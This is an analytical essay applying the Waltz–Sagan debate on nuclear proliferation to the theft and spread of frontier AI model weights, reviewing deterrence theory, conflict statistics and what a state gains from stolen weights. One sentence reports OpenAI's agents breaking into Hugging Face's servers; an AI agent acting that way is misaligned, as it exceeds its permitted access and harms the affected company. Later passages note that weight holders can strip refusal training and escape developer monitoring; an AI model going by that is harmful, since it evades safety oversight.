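# Nuclear proliferation optimism and pessimism applied to the spread of frontier AI

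## The argument over the spread of nuclear weapons

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them before. Most people think it is dangerous because each new owner adds to the chance that somebody will fire one. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz disagreed in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that a slow spread would make war less likely because states would have too much to lose by starting one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, replied that more nuclear states would mean more preventive attacks, more vulnerable forces and more accidents. Waltz and Sagan set out both cases, and their replies to each other, in a 1995 book also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. Waltz's position is usually called proliferation optimism, and Sagan's is called proliferation pessimism.

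The same dispute could extend to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Training such a model produces a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model, given enough computers. A thief can therefore steal a frontier model by copying a file, either by breaking into the developer's network or with an insider's help. The thief then has a working model, and the developer still has its own. Capable models can also reach new states through open release, imitation or independent work. Spread by any of these routes, including theft, is called diffusion. If frontier models do reach more states, above all by theft, the world could become safer for the reasons Waltz gave or more dangerous for the reasons Sagan gave. The outcome depends on which of their premises hold only for nuclear weapons, and both arguments have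 more premises than their titles suggest.

### Waltz's case

Waltz starts from anarchy, by which he means only that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each state has to see to its own security, a condition he calls self-help. The spread of a new weapon therefore brings more war if the weapon favours attackers and blackmailers, and less if it makes defence and deterrence easier.

He insists on the difference between defence and deterrence, which people often confuse. A state that relies on defence tries to convince an enemy that an attack will fail, as France did with the Maginot Line. A state that relies on deterrence may have no defence at all, but it threatens a punishment that would outweigh whatever the attacker gained. To make that threat, it needs a second-strike force, which can survive an enemy's first attack well enough to inflict unacceptable damage in return.

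States also have two reasons to strike first. A state whose lead is shrinking may be tempted to launch a preventive attack, which hits a weaker rival before the rival grows strong. A state may instead launch a pre-emptive attack because it thinks its rival is about to strike. If each side could disarm the other in a single surprise attack, both can be tempted to pre-empt at once, since each may strike only because it fears the other will.

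Waltz argues that nuclear weapons help the state that wants to be left alone because they make the likely consequences of attacking it very easy to judge. A government considering conventional war has to estimate the strength of armies, the loyalty of allies and the course of campaigns, and governments get these wrong. In 1914 Germany and France both hoped for victory, although each believed the forces were quite evenly matched, and both could expect to survive a defeat. A government that faces nuclear retaliation can badly misjudge the numbers and still reach the right conclusion. When leaders have to ask "Do we expect to lose one city or two, two cities or ten?", Waltz thinks, they stop calculating the odds and start looking for a way out.

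Waltz argues that new technology does little to upset nuclear deterrence. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, its range and firepower made older battleships obsolete, because battleships had to fight each other. Missiles do not have to fight other missiles, so an old missile can still destroy a city if it gets through. Missiles do have to survive an attack by other missiles, but Waltz considers that a much simpler problem. He allows one exception, a breakthrough in missile defence.

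A deterrent can therefore be small. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had wanted to be able to destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half to two-thirds of Soviet industry. Waltz thinks such American estimates are absurdly high. He asks whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's nuclear weapons at the risk that two surviving bombs would fall on Tripoli and Benghazi. Attackers can seldom be sure of destroying every weapon. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command guaranteed that an air strike would destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying all of them. A state that can inflict such punishment also has no military need to match its rival's number of warheads, so Waltz expects new nuclear states to spend less on arms.

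An old objection is that retaliation makes no sense once deterrence has failed, because the victim's cities are already gone and firing back only invites more bombs. A ruthless enemy might therefore attack, expecting a sensible victim to hold back. Waltz replies that the attacker's choice is the one to examine, because the attacker would be betting its own cities on the victim's good sense. In a conventional war, a state can sensibly attack if it thinks success is probable, but in a nuclear war it would have to be certain of success, which no general can guarantee.

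Waltz argues that deterrence doesn't require wise or moderate rulers. Borrowing from Shai Feldman, a scholar of Middle Eastern security, he says leaders need only be "sensitive to costs". Idi Amin of Uganda slaughtered his own subjects, but he quickly stopped goading Britain when it seemed that British troops might come. Waltz also thinks weak states have more reason to be careful than strong ones. A nuclear Libya would have to watch even its language, because the victim of another state's anonymous attack might blame Libya and hit back. "States that want to be freewheelers have to stay out of the nuclear business," Waltz writes. He adds that weak states find it easier to make their nuclear threats believable, because they are protecting only themselves and could lose a great deal very quickly in a conventional war.

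Waltz claims only that deterrence protects a state's vital interests, above all territory that is unambiguously its own. He concedes that attacks on the lands Israel occupied would remain imaginable even if Israel admitted to having nuclear weapons. States can also go on fighting where little is at stake for the great powers, as the United States did for years in South-East Asia. Waltz does not rule out the use of nuclear weapons, but he says that their use by a small state would not end the world, and that a few warheads would probably sober everyone involved and quickly stop the fighting. This last prediction has much less support than the rest, since no war between nuclear states has ever tested it.

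### The conditions

Waltz attached conditions to his thesis, though he wrote most of them as forecasts. He expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly. Counting India and Israel, seven states had acquired them in the first 35 years of the nuclear age. By one estimate he cites, more than forty countries could have built them, and he read the gap as a sign that most governments did not want the bomb enough. He also preferred gradual spread to either no spread or rapid spread, because he thought states needed time to learn to live with nuclear weapons and to understand the limits they set. He ended the 1981 paper by welcoming the "measured" spread of nuclear weapons; in the later book the word is "gradual".

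Waltz also assumed that two great powers would stay far ahead of everyone else. With only two, each can easily see who threatens it and how strongly. Smaller states cannot combine their arsenals to change the balance of power, because no government will let an ally make a decision that may amount to national suicide. The United States and the Soviet Union would also have strong reasons to stay out of other countries' nuclear wars, so Waltz thought the added danger to the world as a whole was small. He stood by his thesis in the 1995 book, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved, so his argument evidently depended more on deterrence than on the number of great powers.

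Waltz's argument also depends on the difficulty of building a bomb, which he offers as a reassurance. A bomb programme needs administrators and engineers who can sustain an expensive effort for years before it produces a weapon, so governments struggling to last the month are the least likely to begin one. A state that ends up with a bomb will therefore have a trained technical team, however poor the country, and even a state that bought its weapons would have to hire people to maintain them. Theft of a finished AI model would weaken this limit on who gets the technology, because the thief would not need the ability to make one, though it would still need the machines and staff to run it.

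Waltz thought American policy worked too hard at stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, though he did not conclude that Washington should give them to other countries. He proposed judging each case separately, pressing some countries and quietly tolerating others.

### Sagan's reply

Waltz reasons about what a state would do if it followed its interests. Sagan, in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, objects that military organizations hold and would fire nuclear weapons on the state's behalf, and that their actions can differ considerably from what would serve the national interest. He grants that leaders intend to behave rationally, but other people shape what they believe and which options they are given, and still others carry out their decisions.

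He takes two ideas from organization theory, the study of how large bodies such as firms and armies work. The first is "bounded" rationality. A large organization cannot think through every problem from scratch, so it follows standard procedures, settles for the first acceptable option, and looks for information where it has looked before. The second is that an organization has no single purpose. Its branches compete for money, independence and status, and a branch may benefit from a policy that harms the whole organization. Both make it harder for organizations to learn, because people rarely review a procedure that seems to be working and have reasons to hide its near failures.

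The basing of American bombers in the 1950s shows how these habits combine. The Strategic Air Command, which would have carried out nuclear retaliation, planned to send its bombers in a crisis to bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. The plan came from routines of the Second World War, when nobody had threatened American bomber bases from the air. A surprise Soviet attack could have caught the bombers on the ground, and air force rules increased the danger by placing each base's facilities close together to save on pipelines and roads. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed this out, but officers resisted, partly because they feared outside interference and embarrassment before Congress. The plans changed only after the analysts bypassed the command and briefed senior air force leaders.

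Waltz accused the pessimists of an old imperial habit of treating third-world peoples as lesser breeds, but Sagan draws much of his evidence from the United States. He chose the American case as a hard test of his theory because the United States has a highly professional military under strong civilian control. If the failures he describes occur there, he expects worse elsewhere. His theory also differs from the familiar worry about mad dictators, because all of these failures could occur under a sane ruler.

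In his view, civilian control held these tendencies in check during the Cold War. Civilians forced the armed forces to protect their weapons and refused their proposals for preventive war. Many of the states that have recently acquired nuclear weapons, or may yet do so, have military governments or weak civilian ones, and officers who get involved in domestic politics tend to become worse at their profession. This part of the argument applies less widely than the rest, since it gives reason to worry about a nuclear Pakistan but little reason to worry about a nuclear Japan.

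### What stable deterrence requires

Sagan and Waltz give different lists of three requirements. Sagan presents his as the requirements of rational deterrence theory, while Waltz describes what makes a force an effective deterrent.

| Danger | Sagan | Waltz |
|---|---|---|
| Attack while the second state is still arming | No preventive war during the transition | Not on the list; he argues separately that such attacks rarely pay |
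| Destruction of the force by a first strike | Both states have forces that could survive and retaliate | Part of the force must appear able to survive and strike back |
| Firing on a false alarm | Not a separate item; it comes up under accidents | The survival of the force must not depend on firing early |
| Accident or unauthorized use | Arsenals must not be prone to either | Weapons must not be susceptible to either |

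The difference comes mostly from which period each man considers. Waltz's list applies to a force that already exists. Sagan begins earlier, when one state has the bomb and its rival is still working on it, which is when a preventive attack is most tempting. Waltz discusses this period too, just before he gives his list. He says an early strike is safe but does little lasting good, because the victim can start again unless the attacker is ready to strike repeatedly or occupy the country. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear facility in June 1981, and Waltz judged that the raid had only made Arab states more determined and more secretive. A later strike risks nuclear retaliation, because the attacker cannot know whether the victim already has a warhead or two. Sagan answers that "better now than later" appeals to officers in particular because of their training and narrow responsibilities.

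The word "appear" in Waltz's list also matters, because he thinks a state with ten real weapons and ten dummies can deter as long as nobody can tell which are which. Sagan asks whether armed forces that run on routine can keep such a secret. In June 1967, for example, Egypt had more than twice as many bombers, fighter-bombers and interceptors as Israel, and President Nasser spoke publicly of his air force as a deterrent. The Egyptians parked most of their planes wing-tip to wing-tip and flew defensive patrols at dawn, when they thought an attack was most likely. The Israelis had noticed that the patrols ended at 7:30 each day, and they attacked at 7:45, while the planes were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast.

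Sagan and Waltz draw opposite lessons from China's early nuclear arsenal. China tested a bomb in 1964 but, by Sagan's account, had no secure second-strike force until the early 1980s. He partly blames the delay on officers who wanted more missiles but did little on their own initiative to protect the ones they had. Waltz considers the same force, with its unreliable missiles and obsolete bombers, a working deterrent because no Soviet leader could be certain of destroying all of it. Both readings can be true, since the force was vulnerable but Soviet doubt may still have been enough to deter an attack. The two disagree about how far to rely on an enemy's doubt.

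Waltz and Sagan disagree very little about what deterrence requires, and neither wants fragile or accident-prone forces. Waltz expects new nuclear states to meet the requirements because they have every incentive to, and because the earlier nuclear states met them even when their weapons were crude and their relations were at their worst. Sagan argues that Waltz mistakes what rational states should do for what real states will do.

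Two of Sagan's supporting points are hard to rebut. The first is that the superpowers built far more weapons than they needed under Waltz's theory. Waltz blamed "fuzzy thinking" inside the two governments, but fuzzy thinking could also lead a country to protect its weapons badly. The second point uses Waltz's general theory of international politics against him. Waltz does not assume in that theory that every state is rational, only that states which do badly will copy the successful or "fall by the wayside". Sagan observes that falling by the wayside, among nuclear powers, means using the weapons.

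### Allies and critics

Sagan lists other scholars who favoured or foresaw benefits from particular new arsenals: John Mearsheimer for Germany, Ukraine and Japan, Stephen Van Evera for Germany, Peter Lavoy for India and Pakistan, and Martin van Creveld and Shai Feldman for the Middle East. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker wanted a "selective" spread to states that had no bomb but faced nuclear-armed enemies. Most of these claims concern a few named countries or a particular kind of rivalry, so someone could accept any of them and still reject Waltz's general thesis. Waltz never softened that thesis. In *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), he called nuclear weapons a tremendous force for peace. In 2012 he argued that an Iranian bomb would steady the Middle East because Israel and Iran would deter each other; a hostile commentary, *Kenneth N Waltz the Stupidest Strategist*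 (2012), quotes the main passages.

Several pessimists had doubted that deterrence would hold in particular regions before Sagan offered a general theory of why it might fail. Later critics have challenged the framework that Sagan and Waltz share. Cimbala (2017) argues in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* that realism and rational deterrence theory leave out important parts of the problem. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* rejects fear as a permanent basis for international order and proposes trust between nuclear powers instead.

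The most searching criticism applies to both men. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, the National Interest's review of the book's second edition, points out that Sagan criticizes how nuclear weapons are managed but does not challenge the theory of deterrence. If armies could make their weapons safe and invulnerable, he would seem to have no objection left. That is a fair reading of his logic, although Sagan does not expect armies to achieve this. He thinks outside help with civilian control works best in the countries that need it least.

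The review then questions the theory itself. Waltz pictures a defender and an attacker who is restrained by fear. But wars often begin with no clear attacker, as in 1914, or between two governments that each expect the other to give way, as Britain and Germany did over Poland in 1939. If two such governments have secure nuclear forces, a crisis between them becomes what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a contest in risk-taking. Each side knows that the other is afraid and can try to exploit that fear, and the side with the stronger nerve wins. If Waltz has persuaded both that nuclear states always back down, both will stand firm. Waltz partly answers this by arguing that a state cares more about keeping its own territory than a rival cares about taking it. That argument works for an invasion but is much weaker when both governments think of themselves as the defender.

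In *Kenneth Waltz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, called the debate an unfair fight that favors the pessimists, because one disaster would prove Sagan right, whereas Waltz needs every nuclear state to behave every time. This is a little too simple. Waltz accepted that a small nuclear state might one day fire its weapons, but he argued that the wars nuclear weapons prevent would outweigh that risk. A single use would therefore not refute him, though it might if it drew in the great powers, because he had counted on them to stay out.

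## What the nuclear record supports

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the event that would best test Waltz's and Sagan's arguments has not happened. Researchers have instead studied whether states with nuclear weapons have fewer conventional wars, and fewer clashes short of war, than other states. Their findings have changed considerably since 2009, partly because there are so few cases.

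### Wars between nuclear states

Most of this research examines pairs of states year by year. The data usually come from Militarized Interstate Disputes, a catalogue of threats, displays and uses of force between governments. Researchers compare how often conflict occurs when both states have nuclear weapons, when only one does, and when neither does.

Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, made this comparison for every pair of states in the world. He found that the odds of war fall "precipitously" when both states have nuclear weapons, and that wars and lesser disputes become more likely when only one does. He concluded that optimists and pessimists were each partly right. He estimated that two nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war.

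Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reran the analysis with Rauchhaus's data and code. They got the same results but reported that the huge figure came from a computational error (Bell and Miller 2013). In the published article, *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), they used methods they considered more suitable and found that two nuclear states were not significantly less likely to fight a war than two states without the bomb.

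Simple arithmetic also rules out the figure of 2.7 million. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith, 2021) counts 44 pairs of nuclear states between 1954 and 2010, with a combined 1,115 years of shared nuclear history. Even if ordinary rivals went to war every year, a rate 2.7 million times lower would mean one war in 2.7 million years of such history, which is too rare to measure with 1,115 years of data.

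The same shortage of data weakens Bell and Miller's result, because even a large effect could easily go undetected. Suppose similar pairs without nuclear weapons would have gone to war once every 300 years. There should then have been nearly four wars in the 1,115 years, but there was only one, at Kargil in 1999. Chance alone would produce one war or none about 11% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. Nuclear weapons could therefore have prevented almost three-quarters of the expected wars without the effect being statistically significant.

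The choice of pairs to compare also matters. Bell and Miller point out that many nuclear states have other reasons not to fight each other, such as distance and the cost of any war between great powers. In Bailo and Goldsmith's data, 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict at all, and some of these, like Britain and France, are allies. Peace between such allies is very weak evidence for deterrence. The pairs without nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison, because most, such as Tanzania and Turkey, have nothing to fight about.

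### Smaller conflicts and new nuclear states

Waltz never claimed that nuclear weapons would stop all fighting. A common worry, known as the stability-instability paradox, is that they encourage smaller wars. If two governments are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk a limited conventional attack. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which conventional war becomes much less likely when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. If the model is right, the secure second-strike forces that both Waltz and Sagan recommend would make small wars safer to fight.

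Rauchhaus thought his results supported the paradox. Bell and Miller found little sign of it once they accounted for how much each pair had fought before both had the bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith used a different method, synthetic control, on three hostile pairs. For each, they combined other pairs with a similar history of conflict into an artificial twin that never became a nuclear pair, and compared the two. India and Pakistan fought more than their twin after 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear state by the study's dating. China and India did not fight more than theirs, and neither did North Korea and the United States. The paradox may hold only in South Asia, though three pairs are too few to be sure.

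Part of the disagreement may come from counting only direct clashes. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added indirect conflicts to the data and found that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to fight them. Two nuclear powers can therefore be at peace with each other while there is a good deal of violence elsewhere.

Other researchers have asked whether the bomb makes an individual state more aggressive. A post on the political science site Good Authority compares the dispute rates of nuclear states before and after they acquired the weapon. Of the eight states with figures for both periods, six had lower rates afterwards: Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan. The Soviet Union and South Africa had higher rates, but the Soviet pre-nuclear period covers only four years. A statistical model estimated about half a dispute fewer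 per year, but the post puts little weight on that number.

Bell and Miller found that nuclear states had more low-level conflict with non-nuclear states, apparently because their interests expanded and brought them into conflict with new opponents. Suh (2022), in *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons*, reanalysed the question and found that nuclear states start no more disputes than other states and are involved in fewer. His journal article, *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, attributes the earlier result to questionable assumptions about how pairs of states differ. The fear that nuclear weapons generally lead states to bully others seems poorly supported by this evidence, but the finding has already changed once when the method changed.

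All these comparisons treat a state that got the bomb last year like one that has had it for decades. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict* (Horowitz 2009) separates new nuclear states from experienced ones. It finds that when a state acquires nuclear weapons, it becomes significantly more likely to answer a military challenge with one of its own, and its opponents become significantly more likely to answer its challenges. Both effects reverse with time. Pessimists can point to the dangerous early years and optimists to the later calm. The result also supports Waltz's preference for gradual spread, since slow spread means few states are new to the weapons at any one time. Theft of frontier AI could create several inexperienced holders at once. It is uncertain whether they would go through a similar dangerous period, because Horowitz studied a weapon whose power everyone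 already understood.

### Three clashes

The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: the Soviet Union and China in 1969, and India and Pakistan in 1999 and 2025. It leaves out a 2020 border clash between India and China in which nobody fired a gun but more than twenty soldiers died, most from blows, falls or cold.

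In March 1969, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Soviet forces hit back two weeks later, and the two sides fought again in August on the Central Asian border. Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and in the autumn the two governments opened talks. An optimist would stress that two bitterly hostile powers stopped well short of war, even though China's arsenal was tiny and, by Sagan's own account, vulnerable. But the weaker state started the fighting only five years after its first nuclear test, whereas Waltz expects weak nuclear states to be especially careful.

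Bailo and Goldsmith's figures show little conflict between China and the Soviet Union while only the Soviet Union had the bomb, and much more after China got it. This seems to count against Waltz's optimism about proliferation. However, the two governments had also fallen out over ideology and borders in those years, and the conflict died down after about two decades.

The Kargil conflict began a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between the two countries, and occupied heights on the Indian side. India fought to retake the heights but kept its forces on its own side of the line. The fighting killed more than 1,000 people, and Pakistan withdrew under American pressure.

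Scholars still disagree about why India held back. Bailo and Goldsmith compare two accounts. Paul Kapur cites India's army chief at the time, who said that political leaders wanted international support. Šumit Ganguly thinks India feared nuclear escalation, though he admits he infers this without conclusive public statements. Gerchicoff (2013), in *Restraining Kargil*, also favours the deterrence explanation. Bailo and Goldsmith doubt that the question can be settled with the available evidence.

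If Pakistan's bomb kept India from using its stronger army, as optimists argue, it also gave Pakistani planners reason to think they could get away with the incursion. Robert Powell, a political scientist who modelled such crises mathematically, writes that the danger of escalation in Kashmir restrains India, which makes low-level attacks possible for Pakistan. Nuclear weapons could have both encouraged the war and kept it small. Sagan's theory also fits part of what happened, because a small group of generals planned the operation, and how much they told Pakistan's prime minister is still in dispute.

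The fighting in 2025 was less deadly than Kargil but reached much further. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites, two of them in cities deep in Pakistani Punjab. The two countries then exchanged drone, missile and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. According to the Stimson Center, India had never before used cruise missiles against Pakistan, and Pakistan had never before fired conventionally armed ballistic missiles at India. The fighting appears to have killed fewer than 200 people.

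An optimist can find a lot of restraint in those four days. India avoided Pakistani military targets on the first day. Neither side seems to have flown piloted aircraft into the other's airspace, and neither army tried to take and keep territory. Both governments made fewer open nuclear threats than in many of their earlier crises.

But India had bombed land that was unambiguously Pakistan's, the kind of territory Waltz thought a deterrent protected best. He could reply that nobody tried to conquer it. Bell and Miller also allow that nuclear weapons may deter wars of conquest even if they do not deter war in general. That would be valuable, but it is a narrower peace than Waltz's readers might expect.

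The pessimist's best evidence is what each side believed. McClafferty (2026), in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*, drew on 30 interviews with Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials. She concludes that both sides saw little reason to use nuclear weapons first and thought they could control escalation, and that this confidence led them to take greater conventional risks. They could also misread each other badly, as when Pakistan publicly denied its drone attack on the night of 7 May and many Pakistanis then saw India's response the next morning as a new act of aggression.

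India later hit the Nur Khan air base, just over a mile from the body that runs Pakistan's nuclear planning. Christopher Clary, a political scientist at the University at Albany, warned in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that Pakistan may have seen the strike as more dangerous than India intended.

American diplomacy makes it hard to credit deterrence alone with ending the conflict. On 8 May 2025, Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business". The next day, after receiving intelligence that officials described as alarming, he phoned the Indian prime minister to urge a way out. The Stimson Center thinks Washington played a major part in the final hours, while India maintains that the two militaries settled the matter themselves. Waltz expected great powers to stay out of small nuclear states' wars and saw this as a reason for calm. If the Stimson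 Center is right, American involvement made the world safer in this case.

*Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* argues that fear of unintended escalation keeps nuclear states from fighting conventional wars. Governments that come through several clashes unharmed may also lose some of that fear and become more willing to fight. India's policy since 2025 gives some support to this worry. CNA's *One year after India-Pakistan clash, a fragile truce holds amid rising risks* describes a new Indian doctrine of responding to terrorism regardless of borders, and reports that observers think the threshold for conflict has fallen.

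### The Cold War

Waltz's favourite evidence is the long peace between the United States and the Soviet Union. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose review in The National Interest criticized both men's reasoning, also disputes Waltz's account of this history. Waltz thinks fear that a few missiles would survive kept the Americans from bombing Cuba in 1962. Trachtenberg replies that they accepted a showdown even though Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, thought it "could well lead to general war". Trachtenberg believes they would probably have invaded at the end of October without a settlement, although they expected some missiles to be ready to fire by then.

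Trachtenberg also denies that getting the bomb makes a state cautious. Soviet foreign policy hardened soon after the first Soviet test in 1949, and the winter of 1950-51 was one of the worst periods of the Cold War. President Eisenhower privately assumed that a war in Europe would be an all-out nuclear war, whereas Waltz imagined the use of only a few carefully chosen warheads. Trachtenberg credits the calmer years after 1963 to political understandings. Without them, he would have expected the Soviet Union to become more aggressive, because the United States had by then lost its clear nuclear superiority.

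These examples are awkward for both Sagan and Waltz. Eisenhower and Kennedy were sane civilians in firm control of their armed forces, yet they were prepared to risk nuclear war over political interests. Better-run organizations would not have removed that danger. But Trachtenberg's case depends heavily on what leaders would have done. Both governments settled when they had to choose in 1962, and Waltz could fairly say that this behaviour is better evidence than their plans.

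### Why the record cannot settle the dispute

Only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and South Africa gave its weapons up. With so few cases, small choices by researchers can change a study's result. In *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins examined whether the state with more nuclear weapons tends to win a crisis. The answer depended heavily on how researchers classified the cases and which statistical model they chose.

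States that want the bomb also tend to have dangerous enemies, so they would probably get into more conflicts than average even if the weapon had no effect. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with nuclear weapons programmes were more prone to crises. Some of those crises may arise because a rival is considering a preventive strike. States that already had the weapons faced less violence from their opponents, but crises were about as common as before.

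Comparing a state with its own past, as Good Authority does, removes some of this problem but creates another. A government may seek the bomb when its rivalries are at their worst, so disputes could decline afterwards because the worst years had passed.

The difficulty of building a bomb, which Waltz found reassuring, is another reason the nuclear record may carry over less well to AI. If nuclear states have behaved carefully, this may be partly because of the same abilities that let them finish a weapons programme. Their record would then be a weaker guide to how a state that stole a frontier model would behave.

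The absence of nuclear war is also less informative than it seems. Seventy-seven years have passed without one since 1949, when the Soviet Union joined the United States as a nuclear power. If the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, *p*, then the chance of getting through 77 years without one is (1 − *p*)^77.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 77 years |
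|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% |
| 1% | 46% | 54% |
| 2% | 21% | 79% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 5% a year. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 1%, although the first would make nuclear war unlikely in a long lifetime and the second would make it slightly more likely than not. Someone who initially thought these two figures equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one, because it gives a 93% chance of no nuclear war so far, compared with 46% for the higher one. Favouring it by twenty to one would take about 330 years without a nuclear war. Near-accidents offer more cases to study, but someone has to judge how close each came to disaster.

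Even an exact figure for *p* would leave out the conventional wars that nuclear weapons may have prevented, which Waltz counts in favor of the weapons. Researchers can't yet tell from the statistical studies how many such wars there were.

The risk may also change from year to year. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), a collection edited by Vipin Narang and Sagan, argues that deterrence is becoming more fragile because of rivalries among three or more nuclear powers, technologies that make arsenals more vulnerable, and dictators prone to rash decisions. More than half of the 77 years fell within the Cold War, when these problems were less severe, so the average risk over the whole period could be lower than the risk today.

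## What a state gains by stealing a frontier model

Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread slowly, and it reassured him that only a capable state could build one. Theft could let frontier AI spread quickly, including to states that could not build it themselves. How much that matters depends on what a thief gets and how long it stays valuable.

### What comes with the weights

A state that copies a frontier model's weights can run the model at once and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the state's own material, such as military manuals. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) points out that neither step takes further research. The state also avoids the cost of training the model. An earlier RAND study, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for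 Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. According to that study, a thief would still need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, and enough compute to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

A state that steals a model's weights does not get most of the methods used to produce it. The weights reveal some of them, but the developer's knowledge of how to prepare data and run the training is spread across its code, documents and staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe such knowledge as the capacity to build frontier AI, whereas the weights only allow someone to use one instance of it. They report that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state with only the weights would miss later improvements.

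A state needs chips, data and engineers to apply stolen methods, so a country with almost no AI industry could use only the weights. A country with a strong AI industry might prefer the methods.

A state that steals a model also lacks the people who trained it. They know which tasks it fails at, what it tends to make up, and which odd behaviors they tried to correct. Developers publish some of this, but the state would have to discover the rest by using the model, which adds to the risk of accidents.

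A state that steals a model also escapes the developer's monitoring. Anthropic recently banned accounts whose use of its Claude models could have supported work on biological weapons. It was able to ban them because Claude runs on systems that Anthropic oversees, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Anthropic could not see what a stolen copy was doing on a foreign government's machines. Training also teaches a model to refuse some requests, but anyone who holds the weights can remove those refusals. CBS News makes these points about openly released models, but they apply equally to stolen ones.

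A government might value this freedom for ordinary reasons. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with leading closed models. Their safeguards wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. A state that rents its AI from a foreign company can face the same refusal, or lose access altogether.

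### The file and the machines

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about one terabyte, which fits on a consumer drive. A connection of one gigabit per second would transfer them in about 2.2 hours. RAND thinks the size of frontier models helps defenders, since a file this large is easier to watch than a design that an engineer can memorize.

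To answer at a useful speed, the model has to be loaded into the memory of specialized AI chips. Using chips with 141 gigabytes of memory each, the thief needs at least eight to hold the 1,000-gigabyte file. Eight chips have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 128 for the temporary memory the model uses while it works.

Eight chips fit in one server, which is enough for a small team. In 2024, RAND estimated running costs at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million words, would cost less than $5,000.

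A country that wanted to use the model across its ministries, factories and laboratories would need far more chips. If one eight-chip server can handle 200 requests at once, a million simultaneous requests would take 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips. The figure of 200 is an assumption, but even if the true number were five times higher, the country would need 8,000 chips.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a nation's power will depend both on how capable its AI is and on how many chips it has to run it. Stealing a model improves only the capability. Theft therefore helps most with narrow uses, such as breaking into computers, sorting intercepted messages or helping a few weapons engineers, which are unfortunately also the uses that most resemble a weapon. It does very little for a state that hopes to transform its economy.

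### How quickly the prize ages

Waltz argued that an old missile can still destroy a city, whereas an old battleship has to fight newer battleships. A stolen model could resemble either, depending on how it is used. If a state uses it to find flaws in a rival's software, the stolen model competes with whatever newer model the rival uses to fix them. If engineers use it to help design a missile, it will work as well in three years as on the first day, even if every other government has a better model by then.

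Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers both closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, and open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. These are its scores for six of them:

| Model | Released | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Closed | 150.0 |
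| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | Closed | 153.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 27 January 2026 | Open | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Closed | 156.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 20 April 2026 | Open | 151.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 |

Suppose a state had stolen GPT-5 on the day of its release. Just over eight months later, anyone could download a model that scored slightly higher, Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Three days after that, OpenAI released a model that scored eight points higher than GPT-5. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the small gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 means little, but the stolen model had clearly lost most of its advantage.

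In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. Using a different index, yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it.

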